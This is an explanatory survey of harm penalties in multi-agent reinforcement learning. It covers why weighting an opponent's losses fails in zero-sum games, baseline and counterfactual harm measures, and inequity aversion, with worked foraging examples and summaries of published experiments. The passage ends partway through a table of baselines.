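# Separating gratuitous harm from legitimate competitive loss in multi-agent learning

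## Why penalising harm conflicts with winning

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent takes an action, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts its behaviour to get more reward from later actions. Its return is the total reward it collects in an episode, which is one run of the environment. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents act in the same environment, and each agent's actions affect the others' rewards. Researchers have applied this method to board and video games, warehouse robots, autonomous driving and automated trading.

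An agent that competes well lowers its opponent's return, and some of that loss is part of being beaten. A chess program that captures its opponent's queen, for example, has done nothing its designers would want to train away. Competitive loss is the fall in an opponent's return that follows from playing the contest as intended. Gratuitous harm is loss that an agent imposes beyond what the contest requires, for instance by disabling a rival it has already beaten, though researchers differ over what "requires" should mean. The obvious training method is to penalise an agent for making others worse off, but this penalty applies to both kinds of loss, and in a pure contest it is either useless or ruinous.

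### The model and the penalty

Designers usually discount the return, so that a reward t steps in the future counts γ^t as much as an immediate one, with γ between 0 and 1. A policy is the rule an agent uses to choose its actions. The value function gives the expected return from a given state under a given policy. The textbook *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer, 2024) extends these single-agent concepts to stochastic games, also known as Markov games. In these games, all agents act at the same time, their joint action determines the probabilities of the next state, and each agent receives its own reward. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same model for agents whose objectives may compete and treats the two-player zero-sum game as an important special case.

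In a zero-sum game the players' rewards always add up to zero, so one player's gain equals the other's loss. The same is true of a constant-sum game, in which the rewards add up to some other fixed number. In most situations outside board games, the players' interests are less strictly opposed. *Social diversity and social preferences in mixed-motive reinforcement learning* (2020) describes mixed-motive interactions as ones where a group's incentives sometimes align and sometimes conflict.

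A harm penalty is a term that the designer subtracts from an agent's reward when another agent ends up worse off. The harm weight, λ, sets how much the other agent's loss counts. *Empathy in Bimatrix Games* (2017) traces the underlying idea to an 1880s proposal in which a player maximises a weighted average of its own payoff and the other player's. A recent version appears in *Counterfactual harm* (2022), which subtracts λ times the expected harm from expected utility. At λ = 0 the agent is indifferent to harm. A positive λ makes it give up some utility for a large enough reduction in harm, and a negative λ makes it give up utility to cause harm, which amounts to spite.

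### What a weight does in a zero-sum game

Write u₁ for the learner's return and u₂ for the opponent's. Suppose the designer has the learner maximise u₁ + λu₂, so that every point the opponent loses costs the learner λ points. In a zero-sum game u₂ = −u₁, and therefore

u₁ + λu₂ = u₁ − λu₁ = (1 − λ)u₁.

The formula no longer includes the opponent's payoff. For any λ below 1, the learner maximises a positive multiple of its old objective, which ranks outcomes and gambles over them as before. An agent with λ = 0.9 therefore has the same best policy as an agent with λ = 0. At λ = 1, every outcome scores zero and the agent has no reason to choose one over another. Above 1, the sign flips and the best policy is to lose by the widest margin. No value of λ makes the agent try to win while doing less harm to its opponent.

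Small changes to the set-up do not help. If the returns add up to a constant c, the objective becomes (1 − λ)u₁ + λc, and the added constant does not change how policies rank. If the designer subtracts λ for each point by which the opponent falls short of a fixed target b, the objective is u₁ − λ(b − u₂), which differs from u₁ + λu₂ only by a constant. The result also holds in each state, because the opponent's value function is the negative of the learner's when both discount at the same rate. Reward normalisation, a common engineering practice, can even remove the factor 1 − λ before it reaches the learning algorithm. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), OpenAI's account of its system for the team video game Dota 2, reports that the developers divided rewards by a running estimate of their standard deviation, which cancels a constant factor.

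Apt and Schäfer (2011), in *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games*, reached the same result from game theory. They give each player, on top of its own payoff, a share α of the total payoff of all players, and ask how large α must be before selfish play leads to the best collective outcome. In Matching Pennies, where one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ, the total is always zero, so the altered game is identical to the original for every α. Their formula never produces a player that tries to lose, because for two players, adding a share α of the total has the same effect as a harm weight λ of α/(1 + α), which approaches 1 without reaching it. A designer who sets λ directly could set it above 1, and the player would then try to lose.

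In a mixed-motive game, the same weight λ can change which action is best. In the Prisoner's Dilemma that Albrecht and colleagues use, each player gets −1 if both cooperate and −3 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 0 and the cooperator gets −5. Against a cooperating partner, defection gains a player one point and loses the partner four, so cooperation becomes the better reply once λ exceeds 1/4. Against a defecting partner, defection saves a player two points and loses the partner three, so λ must exceed 2/3. *Social Preferences and Cooperation* (2026) uses the same kind of payoff, with a separate weight for each player on the partner's result, and finds that mutual cooperation is an equilibrium when both weights are high enough.

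A harm weight λ rules out an action when the agent's gain divided by the opponent's loss is below λ. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this ratio for defection is 1/4 or 2/3, depending on what the partner does, so a λ above 2/3 rules out defection in both cases. In a zero-sum game, the ratio is 1 for every action that benefits the agent, so a λ below 1 forbids none of these actions and a λ above 1 forbids all of them, including ordinary good moves.

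### Counting only losses below zero

A natural fix is to ignore the opponent's gains and penalise only its losses below some baseline. With a baseline of 0, the learner maximises u₁ − λ·max(0, −u₂). In a zero-sum game, the opponent's payoff is negative exactly when the learner's is positive, so the penalty multiplies the learner's wins by 1 − λ and leaves its losses unchanged.

For λ below 1, the learner still ranks guaranteed outcomes as before, because a bigger win remains better than a smaller one, but its choices involving risk can change. Suppose it can take a sure gain of 2, or an even chance of gaining 6 or losing 1. Without a penalty, it takes the gamble, which averages 2.5. At λ = 0.6, the sure gain is worth 0.4 × 2 = 0.8. The gamble's gain of 6 shrinks to 2.4 while its loss of 1 is unchanged, so the gamble averages 0.7 and the learner takes the sure gain. The switch happens at λ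 = 0.5, where both options are worth 1.

The designer wanted to protect the opponent but has produced a cautious player instead. In this example the caution leaves the opponent better off on average, at −2 rather than −2.5, but the calculation did not account for whether any of the loss was unnecessary. *Counterfactual harm* separates aversion to harm from aversion to risk, using agents that manage an investment for a client called Alice. A risk-averse agent subtracts a multiple of the variance from the expected return, while a harm-averse agent subtracts a multiple of the expected harm, measured against leaving the investment alone. The two can behave very differently, and the harm-averse one never reduces Alice's expected return. This separation depends on the agent working for Alice. In a zero-sum game, the harm to an opponent is the agent's own winnings, so an agent averse to that harm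 becomes cautious about winning.

How much this matters depends on the scoring. If a contest can only end in a win or a loss, the best policy for any λ below 1 is still the one most likely to win. If draws are also possible, the penalty can change the best policy. A fair game of Rock-Paper-Scissors, scored +1, 0 and −1, is worth 0 on average, the same as an agreed draw. At λ = 0.6 a win is worth only 0.4, so the game is worth −0.2 on average, and an agent that can agree to a draw should do so.

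Penalties on each point have larger effects than penalties on the final result, and an experiment with the video game Pong gives some idea of them. In *Multiagent Cooperation and Competition with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues (2015) trained two neural networks to play each other. In the usual competitive scheme, the scorer gets +1 and the other player −1. The researchers kept the −1 for losing the ball and lowered the scorer's reward in steps from +1 to −1. This is arithmetically the same as a harm penalty, though they did not describe it as one, because the scorer receives 1 − λ, with λ running from 0 to 2. Under the competitive scheme, the agents learned to score and to put the ball back into play quickly. When both players received −1 for each lost ball, they kept the ball alive for as long as they could, passed it straight across the field, and took a long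 time to serve, since play could only bring them negative rewards. The experiment shows that a strong enough penalty for scoring can stop agents from competing, but not how one penalised agent would fare against an unpenalised rival, because both players were always trained under the same scheme.

### Why the payoffs cannot settle the matter

In a zero-sum game, no penalty based only on the two agents' returns can separate gratuitous harm from legitimate competitive loss. Since u₂ is always −u₁, any such penalty is a function of u₁ alone, so adding it only transforms the agent's own score. If the transformed score always rises with u₁, the agent ranks guaranteed outcomes as it did before, and only its attitude to risk can change. If the transformed score is flat or falls over some range of u₁, the agent has no reason to do better in that range, or has a reason to do worse.

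Pareto optimality, which economists use to test for waste, has the same limitation. An outcome is Pareto-optimal if no alternative makes someone better off without making someone else worse off. An outcome that fails this test involves a loss that nobody needed to bear. Albrecht and colleagues point out that in zero-sum games every joint policy is Pareto-optimal by definition, so a crushing victory passes the test just as a narrow one does. A designer therefore cannot identify wasteful losses from the payoffs alone. If the designer thinks some losses are gratuitous, they need other information, such as what else the agent could have done, what condition it left the opponent in, or what the rules allow.

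The type of action is also not enough to separate gratuitous harm from legitimate competition. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* mentions hitting a weakened enemy and freezing one that is trying to escape as examples of obviously useful actions, and in Dota 2 they are, because the game is about fighting. Many of the small gridworld games that researchers use to study cooperation also let one player tag another, which freezes or removes the other player for a time, but in those games it is often much less clear whether tagging is part of the contest. *Role Play* (2024), a study of agents that learn to adopt different roles in mixed-motive games, found that an agent in an individualistic role tended to use a beam on the others for its own reward, which lowered the collective reward.

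### A foraging example

A small invented game illustrates the differences. A learner, A, and an opponent, B, share a field with ten apples, each worth one point to whoever picks it. B picks whatever it can. A has five options.

| What A does | A's return | B's return | Total | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waits | 0 | 10 | 10 | B picks everything |
| Forages | 6 | 4 | 10 | A picks faster than B |
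| Tags B early and forages | 7 | 1 | 8 | A gains one apple, B loses three, two rot |
| Forages and tags B late | 6 | 2 | 8 | B loses two apples, A gains nothing |
| Forages and breaks B's basket | 6 | 4 | 10 | B cannot collect in later episodes |

Plain foraging is the reference point. It leaves B with six fewer apples than if A did nothing, and almost everyone would call that competition. Late tagging is the only case that fails the Pareto test, because A could have had the same six apples and left B with four. Early tagging passes the test because A has no other way to get a seventh apple, even though B loses three times what A gains. Breaking the basket does not change the returns of the episode in which it happens, so a penalty based on those returns would be the same as for foraging.

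In a constant-sum variant, no apples rot, and early tagging moves one apple from B to A, for returns of (7, 3). Late tagging destroys value, so it cannot occur in the same form. The returns from waiting, foraging and early tagging each add up to ten, so all three are Pareto-optimal. The only effect of a plain harm weight is to push A towards tagging when the weight is below 1, or towards waiting when it is above 1.

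There are at least five ways to decide which of B's losses should count against A. The oldest is to weight every loss at a fixed rate, and *Be Considerate* (2021) shows how the choice of coefficients can move an agent anywhere from selfish to selfless. A designer can instead count only losses below a baseline. *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2024) does this with a term that penalises leaving others worse off than in the starting state but gives no credit for leaving them better off. A third approach counts harm only if A could have done as well, or nearly as well, without causing it, where δ is the most the designer is willing to let A's score drop to avoid harm. A fourth protects B's ability to act instead of its score, and *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards* (2021)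 offers ways to estimate how much choice another agent has. Finally, a designer can penalise A only for breaking the rules of the contest.

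## Weighing every loss the opponent suffers

The oldest of these approaches has no separate category for gratuitous harm. It penalizes the learner at the same rate for every point the opponent loses, and the designer chooses the rate. Acts that people call gratuitous tend to hurt the victim a lot and benefit the agent little, so a suitable rate deters them and leaves ordinary competition alone. The designer therefore never has to decide what a contest requires.

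### The threshold for a single act

The ratio of gain to loss that settled the Prisoner's Dilemma applies to any act. If an act raises the agent's expected return by g over its best alternative and lowers the opponent's by ℓ, it changes u₁ + λu₂ by g − λℓ, which is negative whenever

λ > g/ℓ.

The weight therefore sets how much each unit of the opponent's loss counts against the agent's gain. Both g and ℓ are differences in expected return, so they include effects that occur many steps later. If there are several opponents and each has the same weight, ℓ is the sum of their losses. The thresholds in the foraging example are as follows.

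| A's choice | A gains | B loses | A refrains when λ is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forage instead of waiting | 6 | 6 | 1 |
| Tag early instead of only foraging | 1 | 3 | 1/3 |
| Tag late instead of only foraging | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Break the basket as well as foraging | 0 | 0 now, more later | 0, if later losses count |

A forages without tagging at any weight λ between 1/3 and 1. Below 1/3, A tags early, and above 1 it leaves the whole field to B. At λ = 0.5, foraging scores 6 + 0.5 × 4 = 8, early tagging 7.5, late tagging 7 and waiting 5. Any positive weight also deters A from breaking the basket, if B's return includes later episodes.

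The best argument for the view is that the acts that look most gratuitous have the lowest thresholds, while foraging, which looks like fair competition, has the highest. A weight also lets an agent impose a small loss for a very large gain, which a flat ban would wrongly forbid. At λ = 1 the agent maximises the players' combined return, so it avoids exactly those acts that destroy more than they create. A designer who finds that standard too demanding for a contest can choose a lower λ.

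The argument fails in the constant-sum variant. A gains exactly what B loses from early tagging, so the threshold for tagging is 1, the same as for foraging, and no weight makes A forage without tagging. A defender of the view can accept this result. If tagging wastes nothing, it is one more way of winning an apple, and judging by the payoffs, B has no more reason to complain about it than about A's speed. A designer who still wants to forbid tagging must object to the method, and a weight on returns contains no information about methods. The two disagree about whether an act can be gratuitous when the winner gains everything the loser loses.

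### Measuring the weight a game needs

Mixed-motive games usually leave room for a useful weight, and researchers can measure how large it has to be. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, did this for games from Melting Pot, a suite of multi-agent test environments. In their scheme each of n agents keeps a share s of its own reward and splits the rest equally among the others. Its reward becomes

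sR₁ + (1 − s)/(n − 1) × (the sum of the others' rewards).

Dividing by s gives a harm weight of λ = (1 − s)/((n − 1)s) on each co-player. The researchers first trained selfish agents, adding players to the game one at a time. They then raised the weight in steps, with 9,000 episodes at each stage and five random seeds, and looked for the smallest weight at which the group's total reward was not statistically worse than the best they had measured. Starting from selfish agents made the test harder, because the weight had to change behavior they had already learned.

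In Commons Harvest, seven agents pick apples that regrow more slowly as a patch empties, and an empty patch never recovers. Selfish agents stripped the field. The group's reward averaged 295 at λ = 1/3 and 540 at λ = 0.4, so the necessary weight lies between those two values of λ. In Clean Up, apples grow only while somebody keeps a river clean, and the necessary weight was between 0.4 and 0.5. The researchers recorded one Clean Up group after training with shared rewards, and one of its agents cleaned full-time, picked no apples, and got its reward from its share of the others' apples.

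These results support the view that the right weight is modest and that a designer can find it by experiment. When Willis and colleagues trained new agents to check their estimates, the smallest sufficient weight did better in both games than full sharing, where every agent counts all rewards equally. They suggest that agents learn more easily when their own actions still affect their own reward. In a third game, Externality Mushrooms, any amount of sharing slightly lowered the group's reward. The group did best there when one player behaved selfishly, so the game had no conflict for a weight to resolve.

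An earlier paper by the same four researchers, *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (2023), shows that sharing enough reward is guaranteed to resolve a social dilemma, and gives a way to compute the minimum. This guarantee does not extend to constant-sum games, where the total reward is fixed, because Willis and colleagues define a social dilemma as a game in which cooperation raises the total.

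### Empathic DQN

To weight another agent's losses, the learner needs some estimate of that agent's return. The designer can supply this estimate in board games and reward-sharing experiments. *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning* (Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman, 2019) addresses the case where the learner never sees the other agent's rewards. The learner instead estimates how well it would do in the other agent's place.

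The method extends the deep Q-network, or DQN, a neural network that estimates the return an agent can expect after each available action. These estimates are called Q-values. Empathic DQN adds a second network and a selfishness parameter, σ, between 0 and 1. At each step:

1. The agent takes the action to which the second, "empathic" network gives the highest value, apart from some random exploration.
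2. It observes its own reward r and the next state s′.
3. It updates the first network, which estimates only its own return.
4. It locates the other agent and constructs a swapped state, s′ₛ, in which the two have changed places.
5. It looks up the highest Q-value that the first network gives for the swapped state, and uses it as an estimate of the other agent's prospects.
6. It computes a weighted average, σ·[r + γ max Q(s′, a)] + (1 − σ)·γ max Q(s′ₛ, a).
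7. It adjusts the second network towards that average.

At σ = 1, the formula is ordinary DQN. Otherwise, it corresponds to a harm weight of about (1 − σ)/σ, which is 1 at σ = 0.5 and 3 at σ = 0.25. It has no term for the other agent's immediate reward because the learner cannot observe that reward.

The first experiment put a robot and a cat in a small gridworld. The robot received one point for every step it stayed in operation, up to 500 steps, and the cat wandered at random. When they collided, whichever had been above or to the right harmed the other. Harm to the robot ended the episode, while harm to the cat removed it from the grid. Bussmann and colleagues compared robots at several levels of selfishness with a DQN that lost 100 points for harming the cat, and averaged five runs of each. More selfish robots harmed the cat more often. Less selfish robots learned more slowly and survived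 less well during training, but eventually learned to survive without harming the cat.

Bussmann and colleagues call harm to the cat an unnecessary side effect. Yet they also explain that selfish robots survived more easily because harming the cat removed the only danger in the environment, which means that g in the threshold was well above zero. The harm was unnecessary in the sense that a robot could learn to survive without it, though with more training and less safety. That is a judgement about what the robot needed, and the weighting view was supposed to remove the need for such judgements. The algorithm does not use it and trades the robot's safety against the cat's at the rate σ sets.

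In the second experiment, a robot and a randomly moving human shared a grid with nine batteries. Each agent's first battery was worth 1 point to it, its second 0.9, its third 0.8, and so on. A robot that already holds five batteries gains 0.5 from a sixth, while a human who holds one would gain 0.9 from the same battery. If the human would otherwise have picked it up, g/ℓ is about 0.56, and the ratio keeps falling as the robot collects more. Consistent with this, the robot took fewer batteries as σ fell. It took most of them at σ = 1 and fewer than the human at σ = 0.25, and the split was most equal at σ = 0.5.

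### The reward functions of *Be Considerate*

In *Be Considerate*, the acting agent finishes its task first, and other agents then use the same environment, following fixed policies. The designer instead gives the acting agent the others' returns as a set of possible value functions V, each with a probability P(V). These can stand for different agents or different guesses about one agent. The acting agent receives α₁ times its usual reward at each step, plus γα₂F(s′) when it reaches a final state s′. The coefficients α₁ and α₂ set how much weight it gives to itself and to others, so α₂ plays the role of λ when α₁ = 1. The paper proposes several versions of F.

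| Version | F(s′) | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | Σ P(V)·V(s′) | Counts the average outcome for others |
| Worst case | min V(s′), over every V with P(V) > 0 | Guards against rare disasters |
| Negative change only | Σ P(V)·min(V(s′), V(s₀)) | Counts losses from the starting state s₀ but gives no credit for gains |
| Worst-off agent | min over agents i of αᵢ times i's expected value | Counts only the agent who would do worst |

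The third version is the simplest example of measuring harm against a baseline. The fourth replaces the common coefficient α₂ with a separate αᵢ for each agent. The published paper adds another version based on options, which are skills that an agent can start from a given set of states. This version rewards the acting agent according to the probability that the next agent will be able to start its skill.

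In one experiment, six agents take turns playing with a doll, and the first decides where to leave it. The choice of F changes that decision, even with α₂ fixed at 10. With the expected-value version, the first agent leaves the doll close to most of the others. With the worst-case version, it places the doll to shorten the trip for whoever is furthest away. With the negative-change version, it leaves the doll where it was, because moving it would make things worse for agent 6. The weight is the same in all three cases, so the designer needs another basis for choosing among these policies.

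A second experiment shows what happens when one agent's weight is too high. Three agents walk to an exit, losing a point per step, and the second agent loses 20 points if anybody crosses its garden. When the acting agent puts no weight on the garden's owner, it walks straight through. At a weight of 1, it goes around. At a weight of 10, it gives up 50 points to build a fence, and the third agent then has to take the longer path as well.

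The last version covers agents that act at the same time. Each step, the acting agent receives α₁ times its own reward plus αᵢ times the reward it expects agent i to have received. The researchers tested it in Craft-World, a gridworld modelled on Minecraft, in which two agents each need the only key to enter a factory and make a box. The optimal policy depends on α₂ as follows.

| α₂ | What the acting agent does | Its return | Second agent's return | Total |
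|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.011… | Leaves with the key | −24 | −123 | −147 |
| Between 0.011… and 1 | Returns the key on its way out | −25 | −33 | −58 |
| Above 1 | Lets the other use the key first | −33 | −25 | −58 |

The researchers worked out the switching points by hand, and both equal g/ℓ. Keeping the key saves the acting agent 1 point and makes the other lose 90, so the threshold is 1/90, or about 0.011. Going first saves it 8 points and makes the other lose 8, so the threshold is 1. Almost any weight is therefore enough to stop the agent from keeping the key, while a weight above 1 only changes who has to wait, with no gain to the pair. Craft-World thus has the wide gap between the thresholds for wasteful and ordinary acts that makes the weighting view attractive.

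The published version of *Be Considerate*, which appeared at the AAMAS conference in 2022 with the new subtitle *Avoiding Negative Side Effects in Reinforcement Learning*, leaves out simultaneous action. It keeps a Craft-World experiment in which the agents take turns. The caring agent first returns the key, which lowers its own reward little or not at all. At higher weights, it also carries extra materials to the factory for the next agent. This lowers its own reward a lot and helps the other agent only a little, so their average reward falls.

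The agent receives the reward for its effect on others only at the end, so an agent that expects a bad final score may do better by never finishing. The researchers prove that this cannot happen if rewards are undiscounted, every step has a negative reward and some policy always reaches an end. They list it as a limitation in other settings.

### Weighting the gap between the players

Other researchers have penalised differences between the players' rewards instead of the losses themselves. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, adapted a model from behavioural economics in which people dislike unequal outcomes. For two players it is

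u₁ − α·max(u₂ − u₁, 0) − β·max(u₁ − u₂, 0),

where α measures the dislike of being behind and β the dislike of being ahead. To apply it to games that unfold over time, they compared running totals of recent rewards, since players rarely score on the same step.

The β term is a penalty on winning, and in a constant-sum game it has a sharp threshold. Let the returns add up to c, and let the agent lead by d. Its own return is then (c + d)/2, so its adjusted score is

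(c + d)/2 − βd = c/2 + (1/2 − β)d.

A bigger lead is still better if β is below 0.5, but once β exceeds 0.5, every lead scores less than a tie. The threshold is 0.5 because a two-point lead consists of one point the agent gained and one the opponent lost. Being behind still scores less than a tie, so an agent with β above 0.5 aims for a tie, whereas an agent with λ above 1 tries to lose.

In the constant-sum foraging game, an inequity-averse agent with β = 0.6 chooses foraging over early tagging because foraging gives it 6 − 0.6 × 2 = 4.8 and tagging gives it 7 − 0.6 × 4 = 4.6. But it avoids the tag only because the tag widens its lead, and the same penalty makes it reluctant to win by foraging. If it could forage more slowly and finish 5–5, it would do so, because that would give it 5.

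Hughes and colleagues trained their agents for cooperation problems rather than contests. They tested them on Cleanup and Harvest, five-player games much like the two that Willis and colleagues used, and got their best results with α = 5 and β = 0.05. In Cleanup, groups that disliked being ahead settled on having two agents keep the water clean. In Harvest, a single agent that disliked being behind could protect the apples by fining the others, although the group lost a great deal of reward to the fines. The researchers also note that agents that dislike being ahead are easy to exploit, and that cooperation required most of the group to share the preference.

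Penalizing agents for being behind can also create gratuitous harm. In one of their smaller games, two players sit in separate rooms, and the left room holds twice as many apples as the right. The right-hand player can press a button that removes all of the left-hand player's remaining apples, but gains nothing by it. Selfish agents never pressed the button, while agents given a penalty for being behind, which was meant to make them more sociable, did.

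Social value orientation, a concept from psychology, sets a target for how reward should be divided. In *Social diversity and social preferences in mixed-motive reinforcement learning*, McKee and colleagues represent the division as an angle θ, the arctangent of the others' average reward divided by the agent's own. An agent with a target angle θ* maximises r − w·|θ* − θ|, where r is its own reward and w is the weight on deviating from the target. A target of 0° is individualistic, 45° aims at equal shares and 90° is altruistic.

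A designer who looks only at the total reward can pick a weight that leaves most players with very little. In HarvestPatch, a version of the apple-picking game, groups drawn from a population of pure altruists collected about 1,553 points, while individualists collected about 588. But the altruists scored only 0.29 for equality, where 1 means identical rewards, and the individualists scored 0.90. Most of the altruists gave reward away, and a few specialised in receiving it. In Cleanup, mixed populations with an average target of 75° did better than uniform altruists on both measures, with about 1,939 points against 564 and equality of 0.87 against 0.41.

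The same scheme can describe hostile agents. *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2023) defines a competitive orientation as maximising the difference between one's own outcome and others'. For two players, this means maximising u₁ − u₂, or setting λ = −1. If the payoffs always sum to a constant c, then u₁ − u₂ equals 2u₁ − c, so a competitive agent has the same best policy as a selfish one, and its results would not show whether it was spiteful.

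*Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) combines a weighted sum of the agent's own and others' rewards with a preference for fairness, again as a way to share reward in social dilemmas.

### Reward scales and guessed values

All these methods compare one agent's rewards with another's, but the size of each reward is a designer's choice. Suppose B's designer awards ten points per apple while A still gets one. Every loss to B is now ten times as large, although the field and the players' behaviour are the same. The threshold for early tagging falls from 1/3 to 1/30, and the threshold for foraging falls from 1 to 1/10. A weight of 0.5, which used to make A forage without tagging, now makes A leave all the apples to B.

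Some weight still separates the two acts, since multiplying B's rewards moves both thresholds by the same factor, but the designer has to know B's scale to find it. This is easy when one designer writes both reward functions, as in most gridworld experiments. When the other agent is a person or another company's system, there may be no common unit. *Be Considerate* describes this as a classic philosophical problem and suggests adjusting the coefficients to compensate, but concedes that suitable values may be hard to find. Social value orientation avoids part of the difficulty, because the angle stays the same if all rewards grow by the same factor, though it changes if only one player's rewards grow.

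The learner also needs an estimate of the other agent's values, and Empathic DQN assumes they are roughly the same as the learner's. Bussmann and colleagues defend this assumption for physical harm, which is bad for most creatures and machines, but not for rewards in general. They point out that a robot may earn reward for plugging itself into a wall socket, while a cat would not. Their experiments also gave the robot the means to construct the swapped state even when the cat was out of sight.

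The kitchen experiments in the published version of *Be Considerate* show how this assumption can cause problems. An agent cooks and then leaves the kitchen to the next user. In one scenario, the next user is allergic to peanuts in the food. An agent that imagined itself as the next user cleaned for one step, which would have been enough for itself, but the next user still could not cook. An agent with the next user's actual value function disinfected the kitchen for two steps, and the next user could cook without delay. In another scenario, a tall agent that imagined itself coming back put the salt on a high shelf, and the shorter next user needed an extra step to get it. The agent that did better knew exactly what the next user valued, and the researchers did not try to show how it could have learned this. They warn that inaccurate value functions could lead to harmful behaviour.

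Two recent papers work on this problem. *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) tries to infer what each agent wants for itself and how much weight it gives to others, on a scale where −1 means it values harming others as much as its own welfare. The method assumes that the agents already know one another's rewards, so it helps an outside observer more than a learner facing an unfamiliar opponent. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026) aims to produce cooperation between agents that cannot observe one another's rewards.

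Weighting the opponent's losses can separate good competition from waste only in mixed-motive games, where the opponent's values are hardest to know. In a two-player zero-sum game, the learner can work out the opponent's payoffs from its own, but the weight does nothing useful.

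## Counting only losses below a baseline

A plain weight penalizes A for every apple that B fails to get, even when B had no particular claim to it. A baseline limits the penalty to losses below some reference outcome. The designer's choice of reference outcome then largely determines what counts as harm.

### Harm as a comparison with what would have happened

Under the counterfactual comparative account, philosophy's most widely discussed definition of harm, an action harms a person if she would have been better off, on balance, had the agent not performed it. *Counterfactual harm*, by Jonathan Richens, Rory Beard and Daniel Thompson, turns this account into a formula. It describes the world with a structural causal model, in which each variable is a fixed function of its direct causes and a random noise term. To work out what would have happened, one keeps the noise the same, changes the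 action and recomputes the outcome.

Suppose the agent takes action a in context x and the outcome is y. Let ā be a default action, and let U be the utility of the person affected. The harm is

h(a, x, y) = Σ P(Y_ā = y* | a, x, y) · max{0, U(ā, x, y*) − U(a, x, y)},

where the sum runs over every outcome y* that the default action might have produced, given what actually happened. The maximum keeps only those cases in which the default would have been better for the person. Swapping the two utilities inside the maximum gives the benefit, b. Averaging over outcomes gives the expected harm and benefit of an action before the agent takes it, and these satisfy

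E[U | a] − E[U | ā] = E[b | a] − E[h | a].

An agent that maximises expected utility will therefore accept any extra harm in return for an equal extra benefit. The paper proposes a harm-penalised utility, U − λh, which counts each unit of harm 1 + λ times and each unit of benefit once.

The paper's main example compares two treatments for a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest, half of whom recover anyway, so 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 80% recover. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20% through an allergic reaction. With no treatment as the default, harm is the probability that a treatment kills a patient who would have lived without it. Treatment 2 harms patients who are allergic and would have survived the disease untreated. These two traits are independent, so the probability of harm is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1.

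| | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery rate | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Expected benefit | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Expected harm | 0 | 0.1 |
| Harm-penalised utility | 0.8 | 0.8 − 0.1λ |

Any positive λ favours treatment 1, although the recovery rates are identical.

Richens and colleagues also applied the formula to a published model of how patients respond to aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug. The dose with the greatest expected effect was 19.3 mg a day, and at λ = 100 the best dose fell to 17.3 mg. A dose somewhat below the most effective one cut expected harm by 90% and reduced the treatment effect by only 2%, because effectiveness changed little near its peak while harm was still rising steeply. A competitor could face a similar trade-off in a mixed-motive game, but not in a zero-sum game, where its return can be flat only if its opponent's is too.

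### An agent that plays for itself

A competitor works for itself, unlike the agent in the medical examples, which works for the person it might harm. The competitor's objective therefore becomes u₁ − λh₂, where h₂ is the harm formula applied to the opponent's return. This brings back the problem of reward scales, which doesn't arise when an agent works for the affected person, because its reward and the harm are then in the same units.

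The harm-benefit decomposition shows what the new objective does in a zero-sum or constant-sum game. Whatever B loses relative to the default, A gains, so A's expected return is its return under the default plus h₂ minus b₂. Subtracting λh₂ gives

E[u₁ | ā] + (1 − λ)h₂ − b₂.

A λ below 1 produces the same caution about risk as a baseline of zero. If λ is 1 or more, neither of the last two terms can be positive, and both are zero for the default action, so no other action scores higher. In a pure contest, a strong enough penalty therefore makes the designer's chosen default the best way to play, whereas a plain weight above 1 makes the agent try to lose.

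*Counterfactual harm* also covers agents that pursue arbitrary objectives. It calls an action strictly harmful if some alternative gives the affected person at least as much expected utility with less expected harm. It calls an objective "factual" if it depends only on the context, the action and the outcome, as ordinary reward functions and a fixed fine for tagging do. For any factual objective, under a mild condition on the person's utility, some change in how actions lead to outcomes makes the objective favour a strictly harmful action. The proof constructs two environments with identical outcome statistics. One of two actions is more harmful in one environment and less harmful in the other, but a factual objective must rank them the same way in both. The harm-penalised utility never favours a strictly harmful action.

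The theorem proves that such a change exists but doesn't establish that it is likely. It also gives a competitor little guidance, because the definition of strict harm leaves out the agent's own interests. If the default is to wait, foraging strictly harms B, since waiting would give B ten apples instead of four and do no harm.

A doctor never sees how the same patient would have fared untreated, but a game designer can rerun a simulated episode from the same state, with the same random seed and the default policy in A's place. A rerun isn't possible when the opponent is a person or a company in a live market. Even in simulation, B may have learned its policy by playing against A, and an opponent trained against the default might play differently.

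### Choosing a baseline for a contest

*Counterfactual harm* offers no general method for choosing the default and treats it as part of the question. A doctor who neglects a treatment that the guidelines require harms the patient, because doctors give that treatment by default, whereas a bystander who fails to treat a dying patient does not harm him, because bystanders do not treat people by default. Alice does not harm Bob by keeping her own golf clubs, but a shop clerk harms him by withholding clubs he has paid for. These verdicts all depend on a prior view about what the agent owed the other person, so the designer of a contest needs a view about what one competitor owes another.

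The foraging example shows how much the choice matters. The table gives the harm from each of A's acts under several baselines.

| Baseline | B's return | Foraging | Early tag | Late tag | What A does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What B holds at the start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Tags early at any λ |
| A does nothing, or is absent | 10 | 6 | 9 | 8 | Tags early below 1/3, forages up to 1, then waits |
| B's equilibrium value | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Tags early at any λ |
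| An ordinary forager in A's place | 4 | 0 | 3 | 2 | Tags early below 1/3, forages above |

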